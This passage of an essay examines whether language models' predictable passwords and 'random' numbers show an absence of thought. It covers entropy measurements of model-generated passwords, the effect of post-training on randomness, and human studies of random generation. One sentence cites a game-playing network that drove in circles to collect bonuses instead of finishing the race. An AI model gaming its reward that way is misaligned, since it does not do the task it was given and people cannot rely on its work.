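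The purpose of the request may also differ. A stranger asked for a password in the street can guess that it won't protect anything, and may treat the question as a game. Millière and Rathkopf mention a similar problem with the mirror test, in which researchers mark an animal and watch whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal might recognize itself but not care about the mark. A model also can't tell from a short request whether the password is for a bank account or for an example in a tutorial. Telling both the stranger and the model what the password is for would make the comparison fairer and a weak password harder to excuse.

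### One person, fifty times

Comparing many chats with many people also makes the model look worse than it should. Researchers often put the same request to a model in many fresh chats and count how often the same answer comes back. Fifty such chats are more like one person who answers fifty times, forgetting each answer before giving the next, than like fifty people. Every chat starts with the same network and the same text, whereas fifty people had different childhoods and have pets with different names. The probabilities for the model's first token are therefore the same in each chat, and only the random draws differ.

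Suppose fifty people each have a different favorite password and give it half the time. If a researcher collects one password from each of them, probably no two will match. If the researcher instead asks one person fifty times, wiping their memory after each answer, the favorite will turn up about 25 times. Each person is equally predictable in both cases, because their most likely password always has a probability of 1/2, which is a min-entropy of 1 bit. An attacker who doesn't know which of the fifty people chose a password has a harder problem, because the most likely password then has a probability of only 1/100, which is a min-entropy of about 6.6 bits. The extra bits come from the differences between people and don't measure how good anyone is at being random.

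Repetition across fresh chats is therefore weak evidence against thought unless we know how often a person with no memory of earlier requests would repeat a password. The repetition is a serious security problem, because many people use the same model and an attacker who learns its most common passwords can try them on all of those users. But this problem comes from sharing one source of passwords, and it would be just as serious if the source were a thinking person.

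People with ordinary memories can also deliberately avoid repeating themselves. To compare them fairly with a model, a researcher could ask the model for fifty passwords in a single chat, where the earlier passwords stay in its input.

An illness called transient global amnesia comes close to wiping a person's memory fifty times, which nobody can do to a volunteer. It suddenly prevents a person from forming new memories, on average for six to eight hours. According to the German Society of Neurology, patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds and repeatedly ask about the time and their situation. They can still cook or drive a car. The Merck Manual's *Transient Global Amnesia*, a reference page for doctors, lists language, attention and social skills among the abilities patients keep.

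*Loops*, a 2011 episode of the US radio show Radiolab, includes recordings of a patient named Mary Sue Campbell. About every 90 seconds, she asked her daughter for the date, heard that it was August 24, realized she had missed her birthday and said "Darn" in the same way each time. Soon afterward she would remark that this was creepy, and then start again. Her doctor, Jonathan Vlahos, had seen about six such patients and described them all as broken records, down to their phrasing. He said this made the brain seem a bit more like a machine that gets the same inputs again and again.

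Campbell could clearly think during the episode. At home, she left her daughter a message saying something was wrong, and then explained on the phone that the date on her calendar couldn't be right. In the hospital, she was astonished when her daughter told her that they had been having the same conversation for two and a half hours. So a thinking person who keeps returning to the same starting point can repeat herself almost word for word.

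Her case is weaker evidence about passwords. Someone who wakes up to a missing month has an urgent reason to ask for the date, and Campbell's daughter gave her much the same answers each time, which would have helped the conversation repeat. The illness itself might also make people repetitive. A request for 16 random characters allows far more variation, and a patient's answers might well vary. The recordings undermine the assumption that a thinker would never repeat itself like this, but they don't show that a person without memory would repeat passwords as often as a model does.

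### Biases against machines

The first premise of the password argument assumes that thinkers are more careful than most people. The philosopher Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this kind of mistake anthropofabulation, which combines a human-centered definition of a mental ability with an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform. Buckner first used the word about research on animals. Some researchers had tested children sitting on the lap of someone they knew, but chimpanzees with a stranger behind Plexiglas, without considering how much the familiar lap might help.

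Buckner finds the same bias in complaints about neural networks. Critics say that a network needs millions of pictures to learn what a child learns from a single toy. But people see about 10 to 12 separate images a second, so ten minutes with a toy provide 6,000 to 7,200 views, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner therefore thinks a fair count of the child's training examples would be in the tens of thousands. Critics also cite a network that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles to collect bonuses, without finishing the race. Some people playing the video game Fallout 4 have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues of a baseball player because each one earned them a few points. We blame the game's design for this rather than concluding that the players can't think.

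Buckner also distrusts words like "real" and "genuine" in this debate, because a critic can give them a stricter meaning each time a machine meets the old one. One group of critics defined "real" learning so that the learner must demonstrate what it has learned from formal definitions. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk. When plagiarist wrote that Claude was "not actually thinking", the meaning of "actually" could shift in the same way. A critic can avoid this problem by stating a standard in advance and checking that ordinary people meet it.

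Buckner's paper is about image recognition and games and deliberately leaves out language. It aims only to remove bad objections. If people share a machine's fault, the fault can't show that the machine lacks a mind, or that it has one.

Even someone with a realistic view of people can be unfair to machines in the two ways that Millière and Rathkopf describe. The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is ignoring the possibility that a system has an ability but failed for some other reason. For example, models matched average people on analogies between strings of letters, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. The researchers took this as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which is easy for a person who can look at it but hard for a model without tools.

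Sometimes a system needs more time to compute. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model that can repeat an internal step many times before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, but had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favored "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks". A researcher who had looked only at the early answer would have underestimated the model.

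Mechanistic chauvinism, the other bias, means denying that a system has an ability because it does the job differently from people. For example, someone might deny that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add because it doesn't use the method taught in school. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether its own method works reliably for new sums, and if it does, they would count it as adding. Unlike anthropofabulation, this bias concerns how people do something rather than how well they do it. Someone could know how bad people are at making up passwords and still insist that drawing tokens can't be part of thinking because people don't do it.

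The password argument is a case of auxiliary oversight if the ability in question is making a secure password. Claude ran a secure generator once jonas21 added "using Python", so it had that ability all along, and the short request hid it. But if the question is whether Claude notices on its own that typing is a bad method, the two extra words give away the answer. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability that researchers want to measure, and aix1 and plagiarist were arguing about the choice of method itself. Fairer help would be letting the model work on the request for longer, or telling it that the password will protect a bank account.

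Defenders of models can also misuse the idea, because they can always imagine that a hidden obstacle caused a failure. They should have to name the obstacle, remove it and see whether the result changes, as Lampinen did.

### From human-like answers to human-like thought

The comparison with a stranger doesn't show that a model thinks much as people do, even if it makes up passwords much as they do. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature*, a model built to match human choices. They took a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data the researchers had held back better than the models that psychologists had designed for the purpose.

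Centaur's developers saw this as a step toward a unified theory of the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts what people do without proposing a mechanism, and so might become a unified model of behavior but not of cognition. The paper adds that Centaur could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. If the same method predicted the pecking of pigeons equally well, its success with people would be little evidence of what is special in human thought.

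*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticizes inferring human-like cognition from choices that match people's. A test that measures only choices can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't if both make the same choices. The paper compares this standard to behaviorism, and Block's look-up machine is an extreme example of how it can fail. Centaur's neural network and the brain's differ in fundamental ways, so the fact that both are neural networks doesn't justify the inference either.

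Both criticisms seem right that a match in choices can prove little, but they don't show that Centaur does no thinking. Learning something about how people choose might help a network predict their choices. Researchers could test whether Centaur has learned this by changing what they find inside it, as they did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a network that had learned how people choose might not choose that way itself, just as a parent can predict that a toddler will want the red cup without wanting it too.

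Centaur also shows that developers can train a model to be more human-like. Ordinary post-training instead rewards the answers that people prefer, and someone who asks a chatbot to check a tax return doesn't want typical human mistakes. Such training could therefore make a model's answers less human-like while improving its reasoning. Instructions can also change how human a model seems without any training. A few lines about slang doubled GPT-4.5's wins in the Turing test without doubling its ability to think, so seeming human is not a measure of thought.

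Firestone distinguishes whether a machine works like a human mind from whether it has a mind at all. Passwords illustrate the difference. A simple program that copied the statistics of leaked passwords would produce pets' names and birth years, much as people do, without thinking. An agent that ran a secure generator would produce strings that no person would make up, yet it might have thought about the request more carefully than most people would.

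## What models produce when asked for a random password or number

Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password and got 16 characters, including uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and symbols. The password manager KeePass rated it at about 100 bits, but that rating is based only on the string, not on how the model generated it. To examine how models generate passwords, Irregular sent the request "Please generate a password" 50 times to each of three models, always in a fresh conversation, and published all 150 results.

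### Fifty passwords from each model

Claude returned one string, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, 18 times. Three other strings came up twice each, so the 50 requests produced only 30 different passwords.

Even the passwords that differ look alike. Of Claude's 50 passwords, 26 begin with G, and all 26 continue with `7$kL9#m`. Every password contains L, m, 2, 9, $ and #. None contains a vowel, and 30 of the 52 upper- and lowercase letters never appear. No password repeats a character, which Irregular suggests may be because repeats look less random. A generator that draws 16 characters uniformly from a set of 70 avoids repeats only about 16% of the time. It also produces a password with no digits or no symbols about 22% of the time, which Claude never did.

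The other two models rarely or never repeated a whole password, but their patterns are just as easy to see:

| Model | Different passwords in 50 requests | Most frequent password | Most common first character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 18 times | G, 26 times |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | twice | v, 44 times |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | once | K or k, 41 times |

GPT-5.2 usually offered several passwords per response, and its row covers the first one in each response. Of these, 21 begin with the same six characters, `vQ7!mZ`. Irregular understated the patterns in both lists. It wrote that almost half of the GPT-5.2 passwords starting with v continue with Q, but 25 of the 44 do. It also wrote that almost half of Gemini's passwords start with K or k, but about four fifths do.

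### Estimating the bits

Irregular estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords one position at a time. Of the 50 passwords, 26 start with G, 9 with k, 7 with g, and 2 each with x, T, j and K. These frequencies give an entropy of 2.08 bits for the first character, compared with 6.13 for an even draw from 70 characters. Adding up the entropy for every position gives about 27 bits, compared with 98 for a truly random 16-character password.

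The figure of 27 bits is too high, because the characters depend on one another. The entropy of a whole string is

H(X_1, …, X_n) = H(X_1) + H(X_2 | X_1) + … + H(X_n | X_1, …, X_{n−1})

Here X_1 is the first character, X_2 is the second, and so on, and the bar again means "given". Each term after the first measures the remaining uncertainty about the next character for someone who has seen the earlier ones.

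Adding up the uncertainty at each position separately counts some of it more than once, because earlier characters can largely determine later ones. In Claude's list, the third character is $ 33 times, # 15 times and 9 twice. Taken alone, it has about 1.1 bits of uncertainty. But it is always $ after an initial G, x, j or K, # after k, and 9 after T. It varies only in passwords starting with g, so once the first character is known, the average uncertainty across the list falls to about 0.08 bits.

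Treating each whole password as a single outcome avoids this problem and gives an entropy of about 4.0 bits. This estimate is too low, because a sample of 50 passwords can't yield more than log2 50, or 5.6 bits, even from a perfect generator. The real figure is probably between 4 and 27 bits.

The min-entropy is lower still. If Claude returns its favorite password 18 times in 50, it comes to

−log2 (18/50) ≈ 1.5 bits

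With only 50 requests, the most common password's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%, which corresponds to a min-entropy between 1 and 2 bits. Even at 24%, an attacker who knew that a password came from this model and this request would often get in on the first guess. Trying the four strings that occurred more than once would have opened 24 of the 50 accounts. Irregular sent its requests without the standing instructions that Claude's own apps add, so the most common password might be different in those apps.

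The researchers had better data for GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's software can report the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens at each step. They traced these probabilities through one 20-character password, `V7m#Qp4!zL9@tR2^xN6$`. For the first character, v had a probability of 46%, although the model produced V. Most later characters carried less than 1 bit each, and the fifteenth, a 2, had a probability of 99.7%. The total was about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a truly random password of that length.

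This method takes earlier characters into account, so it doesn't count the same uncertainty twice. But it covers only the sequence of characters in one password, and another sequence might give a different total. The researchers also treated all characters outside the top five as one option, which makes the estimate slightly too low. These limitations are far too small to explain the difference between 20 bits and 120.

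### Before and after post-training

A model can predict text well and still make unpredictable choices. Training on text rewards a network for giving each continuation the probability it has. If half of the coin flips in the training text come up heads, the best predictor gives heads a probability of one half, and software that draws from those probabilities behaves like a fair coin. Prediction alone therefore does not explain predictable passwords, although one commenter on Schneier's post thought that a program built to generate likely words would obviously generate likely passwords. Irregular similarly argues that predicting tokens is the opposite of drawing characters evenly.

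Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared base models with the assistants that developers made from them, using requests for a random integer between 1 and N, with N between 5 and 100. Ansari calculated the probability of every possible answer directly from the network's scores, which avoids the sampling error in the method earlier researchers mostly used, asking many times and counting the answers. The probability of answering 17, for example, is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that spell 17 and the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, the probability of answering 1 would include the cases where the model goes on to write 17.

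To measure how uneven the answers are, Ansari used the total variation distance from an even choice:

TV = ½ Σ_n |p_n − 1/N|

Here p_n is the probability of answering n. The result is the share of probability that sits on the wrong numbers. It is 0 for a perfectly even choice, and for N = 30 it can't exceed 0.967, which is the value for a model that always gives the same answer. Both versions gave usable answers in 15 pairs of models, and in all 15 the post-trained version was less even. Five of the pairs show the range at N = 30:

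| Model | Distance, base | Distance, post-trained | Favorite, base | Favorite, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

In a choice among 30 numbers, the base version of OLMo-2 gave its most likely number a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for each number in an even choice. The post-trained version of Gemma gave 17 a probability of 99.96%. An even choice has 4.91 bits of entropy. The OLMo-2 base model's distribution had about 4.87 bits, and the post-trained Gemma's had less than a hundredth of a bit.

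Post-training also changed which numbers the models avoided. When choosing from 1 to 100, base models typically picked multiples of 10 about 92% as often as uniform random choice would, while post-trained models almost never picked them. Base models already picked the first and last numbers in the range less often than others, and post-trained models practically never did. Like Claude when it avoids repeated characters, the models leave out answers that look too neat to be random. People also avoid the ends of a range. Ansari could not check whether models learn these habits from examples that people write for post-training, because developers have not published those examples.

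The comparison is limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters and requests in English, and nearly all the results depend on one wording. The two versions also needed different prompts, because a base model needs to be given a pattern that it can continue. Ansari gave the base model two examples of a request and an answer, which might have made its answers more varied.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, avoided the problem of different prompts by using the same prompt throughout. They compared a base model with its post-trained version to calculate how each weight had changed, then applied part of that change, all of it, or 25% more. For OLMo-2, after the first stage of post-training, the average distance from the requested probabilities was 0.236 with none of the change, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410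 with the extra 25%.

The distance also grew with every stage of OLMo-2's post-training. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after training on problems with checkable answers. More training on ordinary text did not increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, many of them computer code, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the assistant version scored 0.540. The base models in all three families that Jang and colleagues compared still failed at both tasks that asked for unequal probabilities across five options.

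These results refute the claim that predicting text must by itself lead to predictable choices. Prediction may still contribute, since the first stage of post-training also trains the model to predict text, namely example answers. Predictability seems to depend on which text the model learns to predict and what the later stages reward. If raters like one answer even slightly better than the others, a model can get the most reward by giving it every time.

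Base models are the purest text predictors available, yet several of them choose numbers more evenly than the assistants built from them. This weakens the password argument, which depends on the claim that a system without thought is likely to give a weak password. A skeptic can still maintain that neither kind of model thinks, but uneven choices can't be the telltale sign of a text predictor if training beyond text prediction makes them more uneven. Both groups tested numbers and simple options, and base models might do worse with passwords.

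### Dice, coins and PINs

The larger commercial models do badly at choosing numbers too. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw numbers according to 15 rules, including an even spread between 0 and 1, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and a bell curve. Each model drew 1,000 numbers in separate requests and then another 1,000 in a single response.

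When each answer came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models failed all 15 tests, and the other passed one. When the answers came in a single response, the typical model passed one test and the best passed six. As a model writes a long list, its earlier answers are part of its input and it can balance later ones against them, so the list may look more even than answers given separately would. But in the two models that the researchers tested with different list lengths, accuracy got worse again as the lists grew past 1,000 numbers.

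Zhao and colleagues conclude that models lack a working internal sampler. It would be more precise to say that the software samples properly from probabilities that are wrong for the task, though the consequences are the same for anyone who relies on the result. When the researchers asked for medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answer placed at random, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B made A the correct answer less than 5% of the time and C 55% of the time, so a student who always guessed C would pass many such exams.

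A test with 1,000 draws is strict. The coin that should land heads 70% of the time would fail with fewer than about 66% heads or more than about 74%. A more forgiving test in *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave similar results. It had 448 problems with only 100 draws each, and a model failed a problem only if a correct generator would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tries. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, while Qwen-3.5-2B, a far smaller model, passed 18%.

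One result seems to conflict with the findings above. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for a random four-digit PIN, 50 times each. They report that most of the models chose almost perfectly evenly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception and kept returning the same PIN.

Zheng and colleagues scored the models by dividing the entropy of their answers by the highest possible entropy, so a score of 1 means a perfectly even choice. For 10,000 possible PINs, the highest entropy is 13.3 bits. But the entropy of 50 answers can be at most 5.6 bits, so no model could score above 0.42 by the published formula. Yet the reported scores for the models with evenly spread answers run from 0.87 to 0.99. The researchers presumably used a smaller divisor for this task, perhaps the entropy of 50 different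 answers.

If so, a score near 1 means only that a model rarely repeated a PIN. GPT-5.2's passwords would score 0.99 on that scale, although 44 of the 50 start with v. Fifty draws are also too few to reveal most patterns in PINs. A generator that used only 1,000 of the 10,000 possible PINs would average about one matching pair in 50 draws and score close to 1. A test of 1,000 draws would clearly reveal the restriction, because the generator would produce about 500 matching pairs, compared with about 50 from a fair one.

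The conflict therefore seems to come mostly from the tests. A coin flip depends on a single choice between two words, so any unevenness shows up quickly. A PIN has four digits, and a little variation in each can make whole PINs differ even when every digit has a strong favorite. Most models in the study probably vary their PINs more than their coin flips, but the data can't show that they choose PINs evenly.

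None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, and better models will not necessarily be better at choosing randomly. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, models that people rated higher in a public ranking tended to choose less evenly.

### Temperature, wording and language

Claude's passwords still followed the familiar patterns when the temperature was raised to 1, the highest setting available for Claude. Irregular ran its main tests at 0.7, a setting that the coding agent writing the test scripts had picked without the researchers noticing. At 0, Claude gave its most common password ten times out of ten. At 1, it gave that password twice in ten requests, and the other eight passwords fit the same patterns. Ten requests are too few to show whether two in ten differs from 18 in 50.

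The softmax formula explains why temperature helps so little. For any two tokens, it gives

p_1 / p_2 = exp((z_1 − z_2) / T)

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between options with given probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and on some tasks found gaps of more than 14 between the two highest token scores. With a gap of 14, the top token is about 1.2 million times as likely as the next one at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allows, it is still about 1,100 times as likely. A 70/30 split between the two tokens would require a temperature of nearly 17, at which nearly every token in the vocabulary would have a real chance of being chosen and the model would probably write gibberish.

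Software can also distort the probabilities by discarding unlikely tokens before each draw. Ansari found that a common form of this filtering typically added only 0.035 to the distance from an even choice, so most of the unevenness comes from the network.

Changing the request doesn't solve the problem either. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of 200 requests. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 52% of the time. They also tried telling the model about its bias, showing it examples and having it reason step by step. The best of these reduced the average distance from the requested probabilities only from 0.52 to 0.43. Abaskohi and colleagues found that letting models reason first improved their scores somewhat but left most of the problem.

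The language of the request can greatly change how often a model picks each side of a coin. Zheng and colleagues asked models for a simulated coin toss 50 times in each of four languages. GPT-5.1 gave heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese, the latter well within the range for a fair coin. In French and Spanish, it gave the same side at least 96% of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave heads in 36% of the English trials, but almost always chose the same side in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one side at least 90% of the time in every language.

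The coin results suggest that models choose according to the probabilities of particular words in a particular context, rather than by a general procedure for making random choices, which shouldn't be affected by translating the request. This fits the skeptic's view that models reproduce what usually comes next. But the results cover one narrow task, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's shared features for "opposite" show that a model can depend less on the language of the request in another.

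### Making a model write its own seed

A more promising approach would make the answer depend on many of the software's random draws instead of one or two. Kou Misaki and Takuya Akiba proposed that a model could write a random string and use it to make a choice. The string would serve as a seed, the unpredictable value from which an ordinary random number generator calculates its output.

This method's weakness is that the strings aren't very random. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for 1,000 strings each. Each string was supposed to have 16 characters drawn evenly from a set of 95. All six models used some characters clearly more often than others. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95, and Claude Opus 4.6 used 68. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with `K7mP9xQ2`.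 Irregular reports that passwords from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 often start with `K7#mP9`. Nobody has explained the resemblance, though the two models may have been trained on some of the same text.

Guo and colleagues therefore have the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them character by character. Every character has a standard number in computer code. If the first string's character has the higher number, the model writes 1, and otherwise 0. Suppose the shuffled strings are `K7m` and `x4P`. K comes before x, which gives 0, while 7 comes after 4 and m comes after P, which gives 1 both times. The result, 011, is 3 in binary. Dividing 3 by 8, the number of possible results, gives 0.375. With 16 characters, there are 65,536 possible results.

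The comparison cancels much of the bias. A model may love the letter K, but it loves it equally in both strings, so neither string is more likely to have the higher character. If the two characters are independent, then

P(1) = (1 − P(same character)) / 2

For example, if the characters match 4% of the time, the model writes "1" in 48% of cases, close to the 50% expected from a fair coin.

The researchers tested this by asking for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They measured the largest gap between the share of answers below any point and the share expected from an even spread. With 200 answers from a perfect generator, this gap is below 0.096 in 95% of tests.

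| Model | Direct request | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |

When asked directly, Claude scored about what a model would get by answering 0.72 every time. One string greatly improved Claude's answers but made Gemini's slightly worse. Two strings improved all three models' answers and brought Gemini's and Qwen's within the range of a perfect generator.

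Guo and colleagues warn against using the method for passwords, because someone who knows the model and the prompt could still predict the strings too well for them to be safe. Running a secure generator is also much easier. But the experiment shows that a model with strong favorites can follow a written procedure that makes its choices much more even. Because the researchers supplied the procedure, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would think of one on its own.

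## How well people do when asked to be random

In 1976, the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka published an experiment much like aix1's thought experiment. Students on the Yale campus stopped 558 people and asked them for "the first number that comes to mind" from 0 to 9. The wording appears in *A preference for 7?*, a classroom activity for statistics students. Kubovy and Psotka combined the answers with those from three earlier studies. According to Ansari, 28.4% of the 1,770 people said 7. Someone who always guessed 7 would be right more than a quarter of the time, so the answers have a min-entropy of about 1.8 bits, compared with 3.3 bits if all ten digits were equally likely.

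### Why so many people say 7

Asking for the first number that comes to mind differs slightly from asking for a random one, and people might say 7 because it comes to mind most easily. Kubovy and Psotka thought instead that people choose a number that will look spontaneous. When they asked 166 people for a number from 20 to 29, 27.7% said 27. When they asked 139 people for a number from 70 to 79, only 15.5% said 77, which Kubovy and Psotka thought looked too obvious.

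In a newsletter, the writer Ian Leslie describes two more of their tests. When people chose a number from 6 to 15, only 17% picked 7. The share was about the same when the researcher asked for a number from 0 to 9 and casually added "like 7". People seem to have avoided 7 in that test because repeating the researcher's example would not look spontaneous. If 7 were popular only because it comes to mind easily, hearing it should have made more people choose it.

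Kubovy and Psotka also conjectured that 7 looks so spontaneous because every other digit stands out in some way. The digits 0 and 1 are at the end of the range, 5 is a traditional midpoint, and the rest belong to the familiar series 2, 4, 6, 8 or 3, 6, 9. This conjecture fits the popularity of 27 less well, since 27 is a multiple of 3, unless people judge only the last digit.

If the main explanation is right, people think about how their answer will look even when it is very easy to guess. The same answer from a model may have a different cause. Ansari found that post-trained models avoid the ends of a range, as Kubovy and Psotka's account predicts for people, but hardly avoid the midpoint. The models consistently preferred odd numbers only when choosing from 1 to 100.

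Models also favor 7 more strongly than people do. Leslie reports that an advertising consultancy, Springboards, asked three chatbots 100 times each for a random number from 1 to 10. GPT chose 7 in 92 of its answers, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100. YouGov's *Seven is the most random number* found that 33% of people in Britain picked 7 from the same range.

This comparison has the same problem as comparing fifty chats with fifty people, because a crowd's answers can vary even if each person always says the same number. Someone who knows each person's habits can always guess at least as well as someone who makes the same guess for everybody, so the surveys give only a minimum for how predictable individuals are.

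A wider range spreads people's answers out. *Pick a Number Between Zero and Infinity…*, in Science Creative Quarterly, describes an informal experiment in which someone asked about 150 passersby on an Oxford street corner for a random number between zero and infinity. The most common answer was 3, but only 11 people gave it. At least 43 people named a single digit, and four said "infinity-1". Nobody could have given every number an equal chance, because equal probabilities for infinitely many numbers can't add up to 1.

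Theodore Hill, a mathematician, studied longer made-up numbers in *Random-Number Guessing and the First Digit Phenomenon* (1988). In many collections of real data, such as tables of physical constants, the first digit d appears with a frequency close to

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

Under this pattern, known as Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers start with 1 and 4.6% start with 9. An even choice among the nine possible first digits would give each 11.1%. When Hill asked people to make up six-digit numbers, they started with 1 more often than an even choice would predict and with 8 or 9 less often. The second digits were more evenly distributed. The made-up numbers did not follow Benford's law exactly, but Hill raised the possibility that people absorb such regularities from the numbers around them. If they do, a person who makes up a number is partly reproducing statistics learned from experience,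 which is what skeptics say a language model does.

### Random sequences

In most experiments on human randomness, people were asked to produce long sequences, such as imaginary coin tosses. Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, reviewed 15 of these experiments and found that nearly all reported systematic departures from chance. The most common was switching between outcomes too often. A person who has just said "heads, heads" feels that tails is due, although heads and tails are still equally likely with a fair coin.

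Only one researcher claimed that people were good at the task, and Wagenaar doubted that result. In that study, participants stamped an X or an O on each card. Bored participants may have kept using the stamp already in their hand, which would have canceled out the usual tendency to switch.

The experiments differed too much for Wagenaar to say what causes the errors. Some used two options and others as many as 26, and the sequences ran from 20 items to 2,520. Randomness was also hard to measure. Someone who recites the alphabet over and over uses every letter equally often, and so would pass a test that counts only single letters.

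*Subjective Patterns of Randomness and Choice* (Falk, Falk and Ayton, 2009) notes that a fair coin switches sides half the time, whereas people's sequences typically switch 60% to 70% of the time. It also points out that each person's answer can be faultless even when the group's answers are predictable. On January 14, 1995, 133 players of the British National Lottery shared a jackpot for 7, 17, 23, 32, 38 and 42. Four weeks later, a single player won with 1, 7, 37, 38, 42 and 46. Both sets were equally likely, but the first looks more random because it is spread out and avoids the ends of the range.

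People might produce poor random sequences because they have a wrong idea of randomness, or because they have the right idea but can't carry it out. Wagenaar suggested telling these apart by showing people real and fake random sequences and asking them to pick out the real ones. Two researchers reported that people could do this, though one had used fakes that were very easy to spot. In three other studies, including Wagenaar's own, people could not, and they preferred sequences with too many changes. So a wrong idea of randomness seems to be at least part of the problem.

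### One nearby option after another

An older explanation is that people follow habits such as counting upward, and switch to another habit when the sequence starts to look too regular. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, propose instead that people use a general method for drawing examples from what they know. In their account, a person thinks of an option close to the last one and then either accepts or rejects it. In the simplest version, the chance of accepting it is

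P(accept) = min(1, p(new) / p(current))

Here p is the probability of each option in the distribution the person is drawing from. Suppose someone listing random heights of British men has just said 178 centimeters and now thinks of 184. If 184 is half as common as 178, they accept it half the time and otherwise stay at 178. Over a long sequence, common heights come up more often than rare ones, but each height tends to be close to the one before.

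Castillo and colleagues asked 20 people for two sequences of heights, one that followed the heights of real people, with most near the average, and one that was evenly spread. The participants made the two sequences noticeably different, although several produced a bell-shaped spread in both. They therefore partly succeeded at following a requested distribution, which models often fail to do.

To see what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled each person's sequence many times. In the original sequences, 22% of moves were to a height one centimeter away, compared with 7% after shuffling. The average jump was about 10 centimeters in the originals and 18 in the shuffled versions. People repeated a height immediately 1.5% of the time, compared with 4.3% after shuffling.

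Participants also tended to keep going in the same direction. From the middle of the range, random choices would reverse direction about half the time, but participants reversed only 41% of the time. The researchers therefore added "momentum", which makes the next step likely to continue in the same direction as the last. Versions of their method gave the best predictions of the even sequences for 14 of the 20 people, and of the realistic sequences for 15.

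In a second experiment, people learned a row of unfamiliar syllables and then produced them in random order. They again avoided repeats and favored neighbors, although they had had no time to form habits with them. Yet the model based on habits fit 19 of the 20 people best. Castillo and colleagues object that the comparison favored this model, because they let it assume that people form habits immediately. But a weakness of their own method is that rejecting an option means repeating the last one, and its simulations repeated themselves more than people did. People may draw nearby options and also check the result for repeats, which would combine the two explanations.

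If Castillo and colleagues are right, people produce predictable sequences through the same process they use to estimate probabilities and recall examples. This loosely resembles a language model, whose next token also depends on what it has written and what it learned earlier. But the model scores every token in its vocabulary at each step, while a person, on this account, considers only one or two nearby options.

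### Practice and competition

At least two kinds of study have found something that makes people better at being random, although Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, write that dozens of studies have failed to do so. In *Can People Behave "Randomly?"* (1986), Allen Neuringer had people enter random sequences on a computer and showed them how their results compared with a random number generator's on several statistical measures. At first their sequences clearly differed from the generator's, but after long practice with this feedback, the two were indistinguishable on those measures.

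The sequences that passed those tests might still have had patterns that Neuringer did not measure. But the experiment shows that people's usual poor performance is not a fixed limit. It is unclear whether they had the ability all along, because the practice may have created it. The closest equivalent for a language model would be further training with the same feedback. Telling a model about its bias within a single conversation, as Jang and colleagues did, gives it far less to learn from.

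Competition also helps people choose more randomly. Falk and colleagues cite experiments by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu in which participants came closer to choosing randomly in a two-person game than when they were simply told to be random. In such a game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so being predictable helps the opponent. *Security Through Entertainment* (2010) describes a proposal by Ran Halprin and Moni Naor to use this effect to collect randomness for computers. Because people tend to be predictable when asked for randomness directly, the computer would record their moves in a game instead.

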